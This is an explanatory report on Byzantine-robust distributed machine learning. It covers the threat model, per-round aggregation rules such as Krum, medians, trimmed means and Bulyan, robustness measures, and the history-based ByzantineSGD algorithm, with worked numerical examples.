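# Defences with and without memory against Byzantine workers in distributed training

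## Training a model on machines that may lie

Byzantine-robust distributed training is a branch of machine learning that trains one model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results, through fault or malice. The field grew quickly from 2017. Early defences inspected each round of results separately and discarded or outvoted the outliers. Attackers evaded them by repeating errors over many rounds, each too small to stand out in any one round. In 2020, researchers proved that a defence cannot fully prevent such attacks if it ignores each machine's past results. Much of the later work concerns how defences should use those past results, and what can go wrong when they do.

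### Gradient descent with a server and n workers

A model such as a neural network has a long list of numerical parameters, which can be written as a vector x. A loss function f(x) measures how badly the model performs on the data with those parameters. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, then recomputes the gradient at each new point and steps again, many thousands of times.

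Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it from a small random sample of examples, called a mini-batch. The estimate is right on average, but any one mini-batch has too many examples of one kind and too few of another, so the estimates scatter around the true gradient. Their variance, σ², is the gradient noise. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that averaging over a mini-batch divides the standard deviation by the square root of the batch size. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times the computation.

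In the distributed version, a central server holds the parameters and n workers compute gradients. At the start of round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Each worker i draws its own mini-batch, computes a gradient gᵢ and sends it back. The server then turns the n vectors into one update by means of an aggregation rule, which in ordinary training is the plain average:

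xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. Averaging n independent gradients divides the variance by n, which is much of the reason for using n machines.

### One bad vector is enough

A single Byzantine worker can make the plain average equal any vector u. Let S be the sum of the vectors sent by the other n − 1 workers, which are honest. If the Byzantine worker sends n·u − S, the total is n·u and the average is u.

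Suppose ten workers are training a model with one parameter. Nine are honest and send values near 1 that add up to 9. The tenth sends −19, so the average is −1 and the model climbs the slope as fast as it should have descended. Unequal weights do not help. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one worker can dictate the result of any weighted sum that gives it a nonzero weight.

The trick is crude because, as Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) observe in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, the vector it requires grows with the number of workers, so a server that checked the sizes of the vectors it received would probably detect it. Robust aggregation rules build on this observation. Examples are the median and Krum, which picks one vector that lies close to many others.

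Another possible check is to have every machine process the same sample and compare answers, which exposes a false result immediately. But Blanchard and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of distributing the work, because the group uses n machines for one machine's worth of computation.

### The threat model

The term "Byzantine" comes from a problem that Leslie Lamport and colleagues posed in 1982. Generals of a Byzantine army surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, while traitors among them send contradictory messages. The problem can be solved only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. Training with a trusted server usually requires only that fewer than half the workers be Byzantine, because every worker receives the same parameters from one reliable source. If half or more were Byzantine, they could imitate a full set of honest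 workers training on a different loss, and the server could not tell which set was honest.

Researchers now call a worker Byzantine if it may send the server any vector. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives the formal definition that much later work uses. At most b of the n workers are Byzantine, a fraction δ = b/n. The honest workers follow the protocol and send independent, unbiased gradients with variance at most σ². The Byzantine workers have access to everything the honest workers compute and, in the model of Blanchard and colleagues, to the aggregation rule. They may also collude. The server cannot identify the Byzantine workers in advance and usually has only the bound b, which Yang and colleagues describe as typically a crude upper limit.

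Few real attackers could read every honest gradient before choosing their own, but researchers assume they can because a guarantee against such an attacker also covers weaker ones. The weaker cases include a machine that simply stops and data poisoning, which *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) defines as a worker faithfully running the prescribed algorithm on training data that someone has corrupted beforehand. However, a defence built for the worst case may give up accuracy or speed to stop attacks that nobody could carry out.

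The model also assumes fixed identities, so the same workers are Byzantine in every round. A worker's history is useful only if that worker remains the same party throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if the Byzantine set may change in every round, no algorithm is guaranteed to converge. They suggest registering participants in advance so that nobody can escape a bad record by rejoining under a new name.

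### Where untrusted workers turn up

Inside a data centre, one company owns every machine, and the problem is faulty hardware. Most faults are easy to notice. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) cite in *Agora* to show how routine failure is at that scale. Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, is rarer and harder to catch. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4 per cent of the unexpected GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run to it, and cites reports that it occurred every week or two during the training of Google's Gemini.

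Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared training on faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service with training on healthy ones. The gradient errors were mostly small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and in some cases the loss spiked. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), an error's initial size does not reliably predict its harm, since some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates. The Byzantine model overstates the danger from broken chips, because their errors are not coordinated or based on other machines' gradients. But a record of each machine's behaviour could reveal a fault that keeps recurring.

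In federated learning, devices such as phones keep their data and send only model updates to the server. The server cannot inspect the data behind an update, and it has little control over the devices, which can join or leave at any time.

In volunteer computing, the workers belong to strangers. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter language model, over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. They dealt with trust largely at admission, where a service verified the software that each machine ran. Only the company's own machines carried out the averaging.

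*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join without approval, though the project expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. At least 70 participants joined over the run. On average, 24.4 submitted an update in each round and 16.9 had theirs included. The difference between these averages doesn't estimate δ, because the system capped inclusion at 20, deliberately kept spare participants on hand, and rejected submissions for poor quality or suspected copying.

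The checking system, Gauntlet, comes from an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A validator applies one participant's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small sample of data. It also compares the improvement on data assigned to that participant with the improvement on random data, to catch participants who copy someone else's update. Single measurements proved erratic, and the validator could test only a few participants per round, so it kept a running rating for each participant. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge two remaining weaknesses in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. The scoring may miss some malicious behaviour, and one enormous update can ruin the aggregate before its sender's rating falls. To address the second weakness, they added a limit that needs no memory. In Covenant-72B, this limit scales each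 update relative to the median size in that round.

The finished model was broadly competitive with Llama 2 70B, so the actual participants did not prevent training from succeeding. The run included no controlled attack, and how training would have fared against a patient, well-informed attacker is an open question.

### Defences with and without memory

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, call a method memoryless if the update in each round depends only on computations from that round. The parameters still reflect every earlier update, but they do not record which worker sent what. In a history-aware defence, the current update also depends on what individual workers computed or sent in earlier rounds.

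A defence with memory can detect a worker whose lies are too small to stand out in any single round. Suppose the true gradient of a one-parameter model stays near 1 for a hundred rounds, and honest workers report it with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A Byzantine worker sends 0.5 each time. In any single round, that value is half a standard deviation from the true gradient, and many honest workers will be further off. Over the hundred rounds, however, an honest worker's average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the Byzantine worker's average is five standard deviations below the true gradient. Shuffling the workers' names between rounds would hide this pattern.

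Larger mini-batches would also reduce the noise that hides a Byzantine worker. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that, over T rounds, the batch size would have to be proportional to T, so each worker would need on the order of T² gradient evaluations. Memory achieves a similar averaging effect by reusing gradients that the workers have already computed.

Defences keep their memory in three places:

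- **At the server, as running totals for each worker.** ByzantineSGD (2018) and SafeguardSGD (2020) compare such totals across workers to decide whom to trust. Gauntlet's ratings are a less formal relative.
- **At the workers, as averages.** Under worker momentum each honest worker sends a running average of its own gradients, and the server applies a per-round rule to what it receives. Nothing obliges a Byzantine worker to average anything. The gain is that the honest vectors lie closer together.
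- **In the last update, used as a reference point.** Centered clipping measures each incoming vector from the previous update and shortens any deviation that is too long before averaging.

A stored update holds far less information than a per-worker record because it combines all the workers' contributions into one vector. Centered clipping applied directly to gradients uses past updates but cannot track individual workers. It is permutation invariant, meaning that it would give the same result if the workers were relabelled in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues found in an experiment that its accuracy, like that of the memoryless rules, dropped under a time-coupled attack, in which small errors all point in the same direction. They therefore combine centered clipping with worker momentum.

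Defences with memory also differ in how many rounds they use. According to Dorfman and colleagues, ByzantineSGD uses all T rounds, SafeguardSGD uses windows on the order of T^(5/8) rounds, and worker momentum uses roughly √T. For a run of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these are 10,000, about 316 and 100 rounds, respectively.

### Two yardsticks

Theorems in this field mostly concern convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A neural network's loss has many dips and ridges, and finding its lowest point is intractable in general, so the usual aim is to make the expected squared length of the gradient, E‖∇f(x)‖², smaller than any chosen ε. A defence converges if its bound on that quantity shrinks to zero as T grows. If the error stays above some positive level however long training runs, that level is the defence's error floor. A stationary point need not be a good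 model, since it can be a saddle point rather than a minimum.

Experiments measure test accuracy under attack, which is the share of unseen examples that the model classifies correctly after training with Byzantine workers present. Karimireddy and colleagues, for example, trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs with 25 workers. Five workers were Byzantine in most trials, and eleven were Byzantine in the trials of one attack. They compared the results with the accuracy of plain averaging with no attackers.

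The two measures can disagree because an accuracy figure covers only the attacks that the experimenters tried, whereas a theorem covers every attack its assumptions allow, often under narrower conditions. The proof for centered clipping in the same paper reaches only δ = 0.1, but the experiments ran at 0.2 and 0.44. Convergence results also provide little information about performance on new data, and *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* notes that earlier research dealt mainly with optimisation error. Neither measure would reveal a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that leaves ordinary accuracy intact, and researchers treat backdoors as a separate problem.

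### Notation

Papers on this subject use the same symbols for different things. Blanchard and colleagues write f for the number of Byzantine workers, but elsewhere f is the loss. Dorfman and colleagues write m for the total number of workers, while Karimireddy and colleagues use it for a momentum vector. This report uses the symbols below throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of workers |
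| b | upper bound on the number of Byzantine workers |
| δ = b/n | Byzantine fraction |
| x, f(x), ∇f(x) | parameters, loss, true gradient |
| gᵢ | mini-batch gradient of worker i |
| σ² | gradient noise: variance of an honest gᵢ around ∇f(x) |
| t, T | current round, total number of rounds |
| η | learning rate |
| β | momentum: the weight a worker gives its old average when it adds a new gradient |
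| α = 1 − β | the weight it gives the new gradient; the average reaches back about 1/α rounds |

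## Rules that judge each round alone, 2017–2018

The early defences replaced the average and left the rest of the training loop unchanged. Statisticians had long used medians and similar estimators to limit the influence of outliers on a list of numbers. A gradient, however, is a vector with d coordinates, where d can be in the billions. There are several ways to define the middle of a set of vectors, and the rules published in 2017 and 2018 differ mainly in which one they use.

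To compare these rules, suppose seven workers train a model with one parameter, and two of them are Byzantine. The honest workers send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.35, which average 1.0. Both Byzantine workers send 100. The average of all seven is about 29.3, while a good rule should return something near 1.0.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding Byzantine workers can defeat a rule that picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One worker sends a distant vector, which moves the average of all the vectors far away from the honest ones, and the other sends exactly that average. Since the average minimises the sum of squared distances, the server picks the second worker's vector.

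A safer method is to find the subset of n − b vectors that cluster most tightly and average them, but the number of subsets to check grows very quickly with the number of workers. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, calculate that 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, give about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ subsets. At a billion subsets per second, one update would take more than five months.

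Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, combines the two ideas. The server gives each worker's gradient a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − b − 2 vectors gⱼ closest to gᵢ

It then uses the gradient with the lowest score as the update. Distant vectors cannot raise an honest worker's score, because there are n − b − 1 other honest vectors, enough to fill the list of neighbours.

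In the example, each score is the sum of squared distances to three neighbours. Krum returns 1.15, which has the lowest score. Its neighbours are 1.0, 1.35 and 0.9, so its score is 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.125. The next lowest score is 0.155, for the value 1.0. Each Byzantine 100 has the other 100 as a neighbour at distance zero, but its other two neighbours are honest values almost 99 away, so its score is about 19,500.

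Krum requires n ≥ 2b + 3, which ensures that every Byzantine vector has at least two honest vectors among its listed neighbours. With 25 workers, it can tolerate up to 11 Byzantine ones. The server compares every pair of vectors, which takes O(n²(d + log n)) time, so doubling the number of workers roughly quadruples the work.

Krum also loses most of the benefit of having many workers, because it outputs a single worker's gradient, including that worker's noise. Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggested selecting m vectors and averaging them. The simplest version, now known as MultiKrum, computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether it was robust, but practitioners came to prefer it to Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

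### Medians and trimmed means

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each coordinate as a separate list of n numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each list:

F(g₁, …, gₙ)ₖ = median(g₁ₖ, …, gₙₖ), for every coordinate k

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean deletes the b largest and b smallest numbers in each list and averages the remaining n − 2b. In the example, it deletes 0.6, 0.9 and both 100s, then averages 1.0, 1.15 and 1.35 to give about 1.17. The median is 1.15.

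Both rules work as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. They take less computation than Krum when there are many workers, because the server never compares whole vectors with one another. The median has the practical advantage that it can be used without knowing b, whereas with the trimmed mean the server needs an upper bound on b to choose how many values to delete.

The geometric median treats the vectors as whole points in space. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

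F(g₁, …, gₙ) = the v that minimises Σ ‖v − gᵢ‖

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the workers' vectors, not the sum of squared distances as the average does, so a vector a million units away pulls it no harder than one nearby. With one parameter it equals the ordinary median, which is 1.15 in the example. It also tolerates any Byzantine minority. Finding the exact point takes a lot of computation, so servers approximate it by repeated passes over the vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues used three passes in their experiments.

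In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) built an early defence on this idea. Their server averages the gradients within groups of workers and then takes the geometric median of the group averages. The method tolerates b Byzantine workers out of n if 2(1 + ε)b ≤ n for some fixed ε > 0. Their analysis lets the set of Byzantine workers change from round to round, which does no extra harm because the method keeps no record of individual workers.

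### Bulyan

Rules based on distance have a weakness in high dimensions, because the distance between two vectors does not show whether they differ slightly in every coordinate or greatly in one. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest gradients typically differ by 0.01 in each. The gradients are then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 apart. A Byzantine vector could match an honest gradient in every coordinate but one, differ by 10 in that coordinate, a thousand times the usual difference, and still be no further away than another honest gradient.

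El Mhamdi and colleagues turned this into an attack on Krum and similar rules, and found that it worked on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attack does not contradict the earlier convergence proofs, because training may reach a stationary point and still produce a useless model.

Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each coordinate to an existing rule such as Krum:

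1. The server applies the existing rule, moves the chosen gradient into a selection, and repeats the process on the remaining gradients until the selection contains n − 2b.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4b values closest to that median.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4b + 3. It then selects at least 2b + 3 gradients, at most b of them Byzantine, so the median of each coordinate must lie within the range of honest values. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan reduces the error an attacker can cause in a single coordinate from order √d to order 1/√d.

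Bulyan's extra protection requires many more honest workers. With 25 workers, it can tolerate only 5 Byzantine ones, and it then selects 15 gradients and averages 5 values in each coordinate. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) reduced the loss of speed with a variant called multi-Bulyan. They proved that with b Byzantine workers out of n, it progresses at (n − b)/n of the speed of plain averaging, which is 80 per cent in this example.

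| Rule | Workers required | Largest b when n = 25 | Server's cost per round | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | no Byzantine workers | 0 | O(nd) | 29.3 |
| Krum | n ≥ 2b + 3 | 11 | O(n²(d + log n)) | 1.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | n ≥ 2b + 1 | 12 | O(nd) | 1.15 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | n ≥ 2b + 1 | 12 | O(nd log n) with sorting | 1.17 |
| Geometric median | n ≥ 2b + 1 | 12 | O(nd) per pass | 1.15 |
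| Bulyan | n ≥ 4b + 3 | 5 | quadratic in n | needs 11 workers |

### The first guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues defined a property called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Here f stands for b, and α is an angle unrelated to the momentum weight. Writing θ for the angle and F for the output of the rule, the main condition is:

⟨E[F], ∇f(x)⟩ ≥ (1 − sin θ) · ‖∇f(x)‖² > 0

The left-hand side is the inner product of the average output and the true gradient. It is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, so a small step against F lowers the loss on average. To limit how much F can vary, a further condition bounds the second, third and fourth moments of its length by the corresponding moments of honest gradients.

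Krum satisfies this definition when n ≥ 2b + 3 and the noise is small enough relative to the gradient:

C(n, b) · σ < ‖∇f(x)‖

where C(n, b)² = 2 · [ n − b + (b(n − b − 2) + b²(n − b − 1)) / (n − 2b − 2) ]

For 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, C is about 11.3, so the true gradient must be more than eleven times as long as the standard deviation of an honest mini-batch gradient. For 11 out of 25, C is about 59. If the standard deviation initially equalled the length of the true gradient, each worker would need a mini-batch about 127 times larger in the first case and 3,400 times larger in the second.

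The condition also becomes harder to meet as training succeeds, because the gradient shrinks while the noise may not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as showing only that the model reaches a nearly flat region, where ‖∇f(x)‖ is at most C(n, b) · σ. They note that once the model is in that region, Byzantine workers may use the noise to bias the server's choice.

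Yin and colleagues avoided mini-batch noise by assuming that each worker computes the exact gradient on all its own data in every round. If each worker holds N examples drawn from the same source, the only remaining noise comes from the limited size of its dataset. They ask how far the trained parameters end up from the best possible ones. For strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error of lower order than:

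δ/√N + 1/√(nN)

The term 1/√(nN) is the ordinary statistical error from having nN examples in total. The term δ/√N is the error that the Byzantine workers add, and it does not shrink as more workers join if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. For example, with 25 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples each, both terms are 0.002.

The trimmed mean achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on d, if extreme gradient values are at least exponentially rare. The median needs only bounded variance and bounded skewness (a measure of how lopsided a distribution is), but its error has an extra term of order 1/N. That term is negligible at 10,000 examples per worker, but at 4 examples per worker it is 0.25, while the other two terms are 0.1 each.

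Yin and colleagues also tested a mild attack on MNIST, in which Byzantine workers trained on images with each digit y relabelled as 9 − y. With 5 per cent of the workers Byzantine, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent, while accuracy was 87.2 per cent with the median.

The error rates of coordinate-wise rules look less favourable for large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, in the worst case, their error is √d times the theoretical minimum. More elaborate estimators avoid this factor, but Karimireddy and colleagues note that many of them need computation that grows with d², which is impractical for a neural network.

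### A common yardstick

With such different assumptions, the early theorems were hard to compare. In 2023 Youssef Allouah and colleagues proposed a measure that many later papers adopted, among them Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. An aggregation rule F is κ-robust against b Byzantine workers if, for any vectors v₁, …, vₙ and any group S of n − b of them,

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖vᵢ − v̄‖² over S)

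where v̄ is the average of the vectors in S. The left-hand side is the rule's squared error if S is the honest group, and the bracket on the right is the spread of that group. The inequality must hold for every possible S because the server does not know which group is honest. A smaller κ means a better rule.

No rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b). To see why, suppose 25 workers send twenty 0s and five 1s, and the server knows that up to five of them may be Byzantine. The honest workers may be the twenty that sent 0. They would then have no spread, and any κ-robust rule would have to return 0. But the five workers that sent 1 may also be honest, with five Byzantine workers among those that sent 0. The honest average would then be 5/20 = 0.25 and the honest spread 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The server still has to return 0, so its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the spread, which matches the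 formula's 5/(25 − 10) = 1/3.

With 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, the limit rises to 11/(25 − 22), or about 3.67. In the worst case, even the best possible rule's output differs from the honest average by 1.9 times the standard deviation of the honest vectors, compared with about 0.58 for 5 Byzantine workers.

The bounds proved for actual rules are higher. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) tabulates bounds from Allouah and colleagues. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, κ is at most 2.7 for the trimmed mean and 7.1 for both medians. With 11, the bounds are 103 and 87. For a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour in each score, Bareilles and colleagues tightened the bound to 7.8 and 27 in the same two cases. Their bound for MultiKrum with m = n − b is 4.4 in the first case and no better than Krum's in the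 second.

These figures are upper bounds, so they can't be used to rank the rules. Bareilles and colleagues show that some earlier bounds described as tight were loose. A clipping rule related to centered clipping comes closer to the limit when there are few attackers. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives it a κ of 2b/(n − 3b), which is 1.0 when 5 of 25 workers are attackers.

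A κ-robust rule limits the attacker's influence to a multiple of the honest spread but does not remove it. In the seven-worker example, the Byzantine workers do more damage if they both send 1.35, which matches an honest value, than if they send 100. Each of the three identical values then has a Krum score of 0.04, compared with about 0.10 for 1.15, so Krum returns 1.35 instead of 1.15. The squared error from the honest average of 1.0 is now 0.1225, nearly twice the honest spread of 0.063. The median is harder to move here, but the attackers can still place it anywhere between 0.9 and 1.15.

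When all honest workers draw mini-batches from the same data, their gradients have a spread of about σ² in each round. A κ-robust rule can therefore be wrong by up to κσ², and Byzantine workers can hide another error in the next round's fresh noise, which is of the same size. Ruan and colleagues prove that when workers send plain mini-batch gradients, the bound on E‖∇f(x)‖² has an error floor proportional to κσ².

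### Bias without attackers

Robust rules can also fail when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues show this with three cases in which the middle of the gradients differs from their average.

In the simplest example, each of an odd number of workers sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but Krum and the median can return only +1 or −1. Bulyan also returns only +1 or −1 if, for instance, the server sets it to tolerate 5 Byzantine workers out of 25. Both outputs are equally likely, so the errors cancel over many rounds, but adding workers does not reduce the noise in any one round.

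When the odds are uneven, the median's errors do not cancel. If 60 per cent of gradients are −1 and 40 per cent are +2, the true mean is +0.2. With many workers the median is almost always −1, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

Bareilles and colleagues use a similar split into two clusters to show that, for odd n, Krum's κ is at least (n − 1)/(n − 2b + 1). With one Byzantine worker out of 1,001, this bound is 1, whereas the limit for all rules is about 0.001. Krum's error can thus reach a full standard deviation of the honest vectors even when attackers are extremely rare.

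Allouah and colleagues proposed a remedy called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying Krum, the server replaces each vector by the average of the n − b vectors closest to it, itself included. The bound on κ then becomes 56b/(n − 2b), which is about 0.06 when one of 1,001 workers is Byzantine.

A single lopsided cluster also causes bias. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has many values just above 1 and a long tail of larger ones. If a model with one parameter learns to predict such numbers under a squared-error loss, plain averaging takes the parameter to the density's mean, 1.5, while the median rule takes it to the density's median, about 1.26, however many workers take part. The trimmed mean reduces this bias but does not remove it, because it also cuts off the long tail. As the number of workers grows, its result approaches 1.30 if it removes 20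 per cent of the values at each end, and 1.40 if it removes 4 per cent at each end.

The third case is a training run on a deliberately unbalanced version of MNIST, in which each digit class is half as common as the one before. The two most common classes make up about 75 per cent of the images. Sixteen honest workers drew from the same shuffled data, with mini-batches of one image, so most gradients in any round came from these two classes. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median treated the other gradients as outliers and stopped at about 75 per cent accuracy, having learned only the two common classes. The trimmed mean and centered clipping exceeded 75 per cent because they let gradients from the rare classes contribute to the update.

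Mini-batches of one image make the problem unusually severe. Averaging over a larger mini-batch mixes the classes and brings the noise closer to a bell curve, whose median and mean are equal. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that the median and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches. They advise caution with small batches, unbalanced data and language tasks, which tend to produce occasional large gradients.

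### The price of guessing b

Apart from the two medians, these rules depend on b̂, the server's estimate of the number of Byzantine workers, b. Chen, Zhang and Huang study what happens when b̂ differs from b. If b̂ is too low, the damage can grow without limit. They construct cases in which a rule that is robust against b̂ Byzantine workers diverges when there are more.

If the server's estimate b̂ of the number of Byzantine workers is too high, the rule still works but loses accuracy. Its κ cannot be lower than b̂/(n − b − b̂), and Chen, Zhang and Huang describe a rule whose κ stays within a constant factor of that lower bound. For 25 workers of which 5 are Byzantine, the bound is 0.33 if the server estimates b correctly and 1.22 if it estimates 11. If it estimates 11 when every worker is honest, the bound is 11/14, or 0.79, although plain averaging would make no error in that case. Chen,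 Zhang and Huang credit Yi-Rui Yang, Chang-Wei Shi and Wu-Jun Li with finding this loss for the case without attackers earlier in 2025.

They also measured the effect by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. Each Byzantine worker sent random noise. The table shows test accuracy in per cent when the workers held similar data.

| b̂ (values trimmed at each end) | No Byzantine workers | 4 Byzantine workers |
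|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

With four Byzantine workers, setting b̂ one too low (3) lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while setting it three too high (7) lowered it by less than two. One reason for the large drop at b̂ = 3 is that four random numbers all have the same sign one time in eight. So in about an eighth of the coordinates, all four outliers fall on the same side, and trimming three values from each side leaves one of them.

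When workers have similar data, overestimating b is safer than underestimating it, at least against an attack this crude. But overestimating b reduces accuracy more when honest workers hold very different data, because the trimming then removes more useful information. In the most uneven setting that Chen, Zhang and Huang tried, with no attackers, accuracy fell from 65.6 per cent at b̂ = 0 to 43.4 per cent at b̂ = 7.

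## ByzantineSGD: the first use of worker history, 2018

The guarantees for per-round rules depend on every worker sending an accurate gradient in every round, which takes large mini-batches. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) showed that one gradient per worker per round is enough if the server adds up what each worker has sent since training began. Its algorithm, ByzantineSGD, permanently removes any worker whose totals drift too far from those of the majority.

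### The cost of judging each round alone

Suppose the goal is a final loss at most ε above the minimum. Alistarh and colleagues first consider taking a robust average in every round. If each worker averages about 1/ε² gradients in each round, every honest average lies within about ε of the true gradient. The server can then choose a worker's average that lies close to most of the others, which puts it within 2ε of the true gradient. But gradient descent needs about 1/ε rounds even with exact gradients, so each worker computes about 1/ε³ gradients in total. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 gradients in each of 100 rounds, or a million.

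ByzantineSGD averages over time instead. Each worker computes one gradient per round, so after T rounds the server has T gradients from each worker. These gradients are computed at different parameters because the model is updated between rounds. But all workers receive the same parameters in each round, so the honest workers' sums should lie near the same total, ∇f(x₁) + … + ∇f(x_T).

### Why honest errors grow like √t

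An honest worker's errors partly cancel over many rounds, as heads and tails do in repeated coin tosses. The numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10 after 100 tosses and by about 100 after 10,000. An honest worker's summed error likewise grows in proportion to √t, where t is the number of rounds. If a worker errs by the same amount in the same direction every round, its summed error grows in proportion to t.

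The errors are not fully independent, since the parameters in each round depend on earlier gradients. The argument needs only that each error is zero on average given everything that happened before. A running sum of such errors is called a martingale, and results that limit how far it strays are called concentration inequalities. ByzantineSGD relies on one that Iosif Pinelis published in 1994. If no single error e is longer than V, then for any probability p

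Pr[ ‖e₁ + … + eₜ‖ > V · √(2t · ln(2/p)) ] ≤ p

With V = 1, t = 10,000 and p = 0.001, the limit is about 390. A worker that errs by 0.1 in the same direction each round reaches a total of 1,000. The inequality does not contain the number of parameters d, so the test is no weaker for large models.

### The algorithm

The server needs two constants in advance. V is a hard limit on the length of an honest gradient's error, a stronger condition than a bound on the variance σ². D is an upper bound on the distance from the starting point x₁ to the minimum x*. For each worker i, the server keeps a vector and a number, both summed over all rounds so far:

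Bᵢ = Σ gᵢ

Aᵢ = Σ ⟨gᵢ, xₜ − x₁⟩

Each round then has four steps:

1. Every worker sends one gradient, and the server updates Aᵢ and Bᵢ.
2. The server finds reference values. A_med is the ordinary median of the numbers Aᵢ. For the vectors, the server takes as B_med any worker's Bᵢ that lies within a set distance of more than half of the others. It chooses a reference g_med among the current gradients in the same way.
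3. The server permanently removes worker i if it fails any of the three tests below.
4. The server adds up the remaining gradients, divides by n and takes a step. If the step would carry the model further than D from x₁, the server moves it back to that distance.

| Quantity tested | Largest deviation allowed |
|---|---|
| Aᵢ from A_med | 4DV√(TC) |
| Bᵢ from B_med | 4V√(TC) |
| gᵢ from g_med | 4V |

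Here C = ln(16nT/p), where p is the accepted probability of failure. With 25 workers, 10,000 rounds and p = 0.01, the threshold for Bᵢ is about 1,780V.

An honest worker's Bᵢ stays within 2V√(TC) of the true total with high probability, so any two honest totals are at most 4V√(TC) apart. B_med may come from a Byzantine worker, but it must be close to more than half of the totals, and therefore to at least one honest total. So honest workers pass the tests if the thresholds are a large enough multiple of √T.

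The server does little extra work. It can find a reference vector by picking a worker at random and checking whether its vector qualifies, which takes at most two tries on average. The thresholds do not depend on b, so the server has less need to guess the number of Byzantine workers. Only the best learning rate depends on δ.

### Why the server keeps two totals

The choice of Aᵢ and Bᵢ comes from the convergence proof, which assumes that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped with no separate dips. For a convex loss, the excess over the minimum in round t is at most ⟨∇f(xₜ), xₜ − x*⟩. An error in a gradient therefore does harm according to its inner product with xₜ − x*. The server does not know x*, but it can split the vector into two parts:

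xₜ − x* = (xₜ − x₁) + (x₁ − x*)

The server can compute xₜ − x₁, and Aᵢ tracks a worker's errors along it. The other part, x₁ − x*, is unknown but stays the same throughout training and has length at most D. The harm along it is therefore at most D times the length of the worker's summed error, which Bᵢ tracks.

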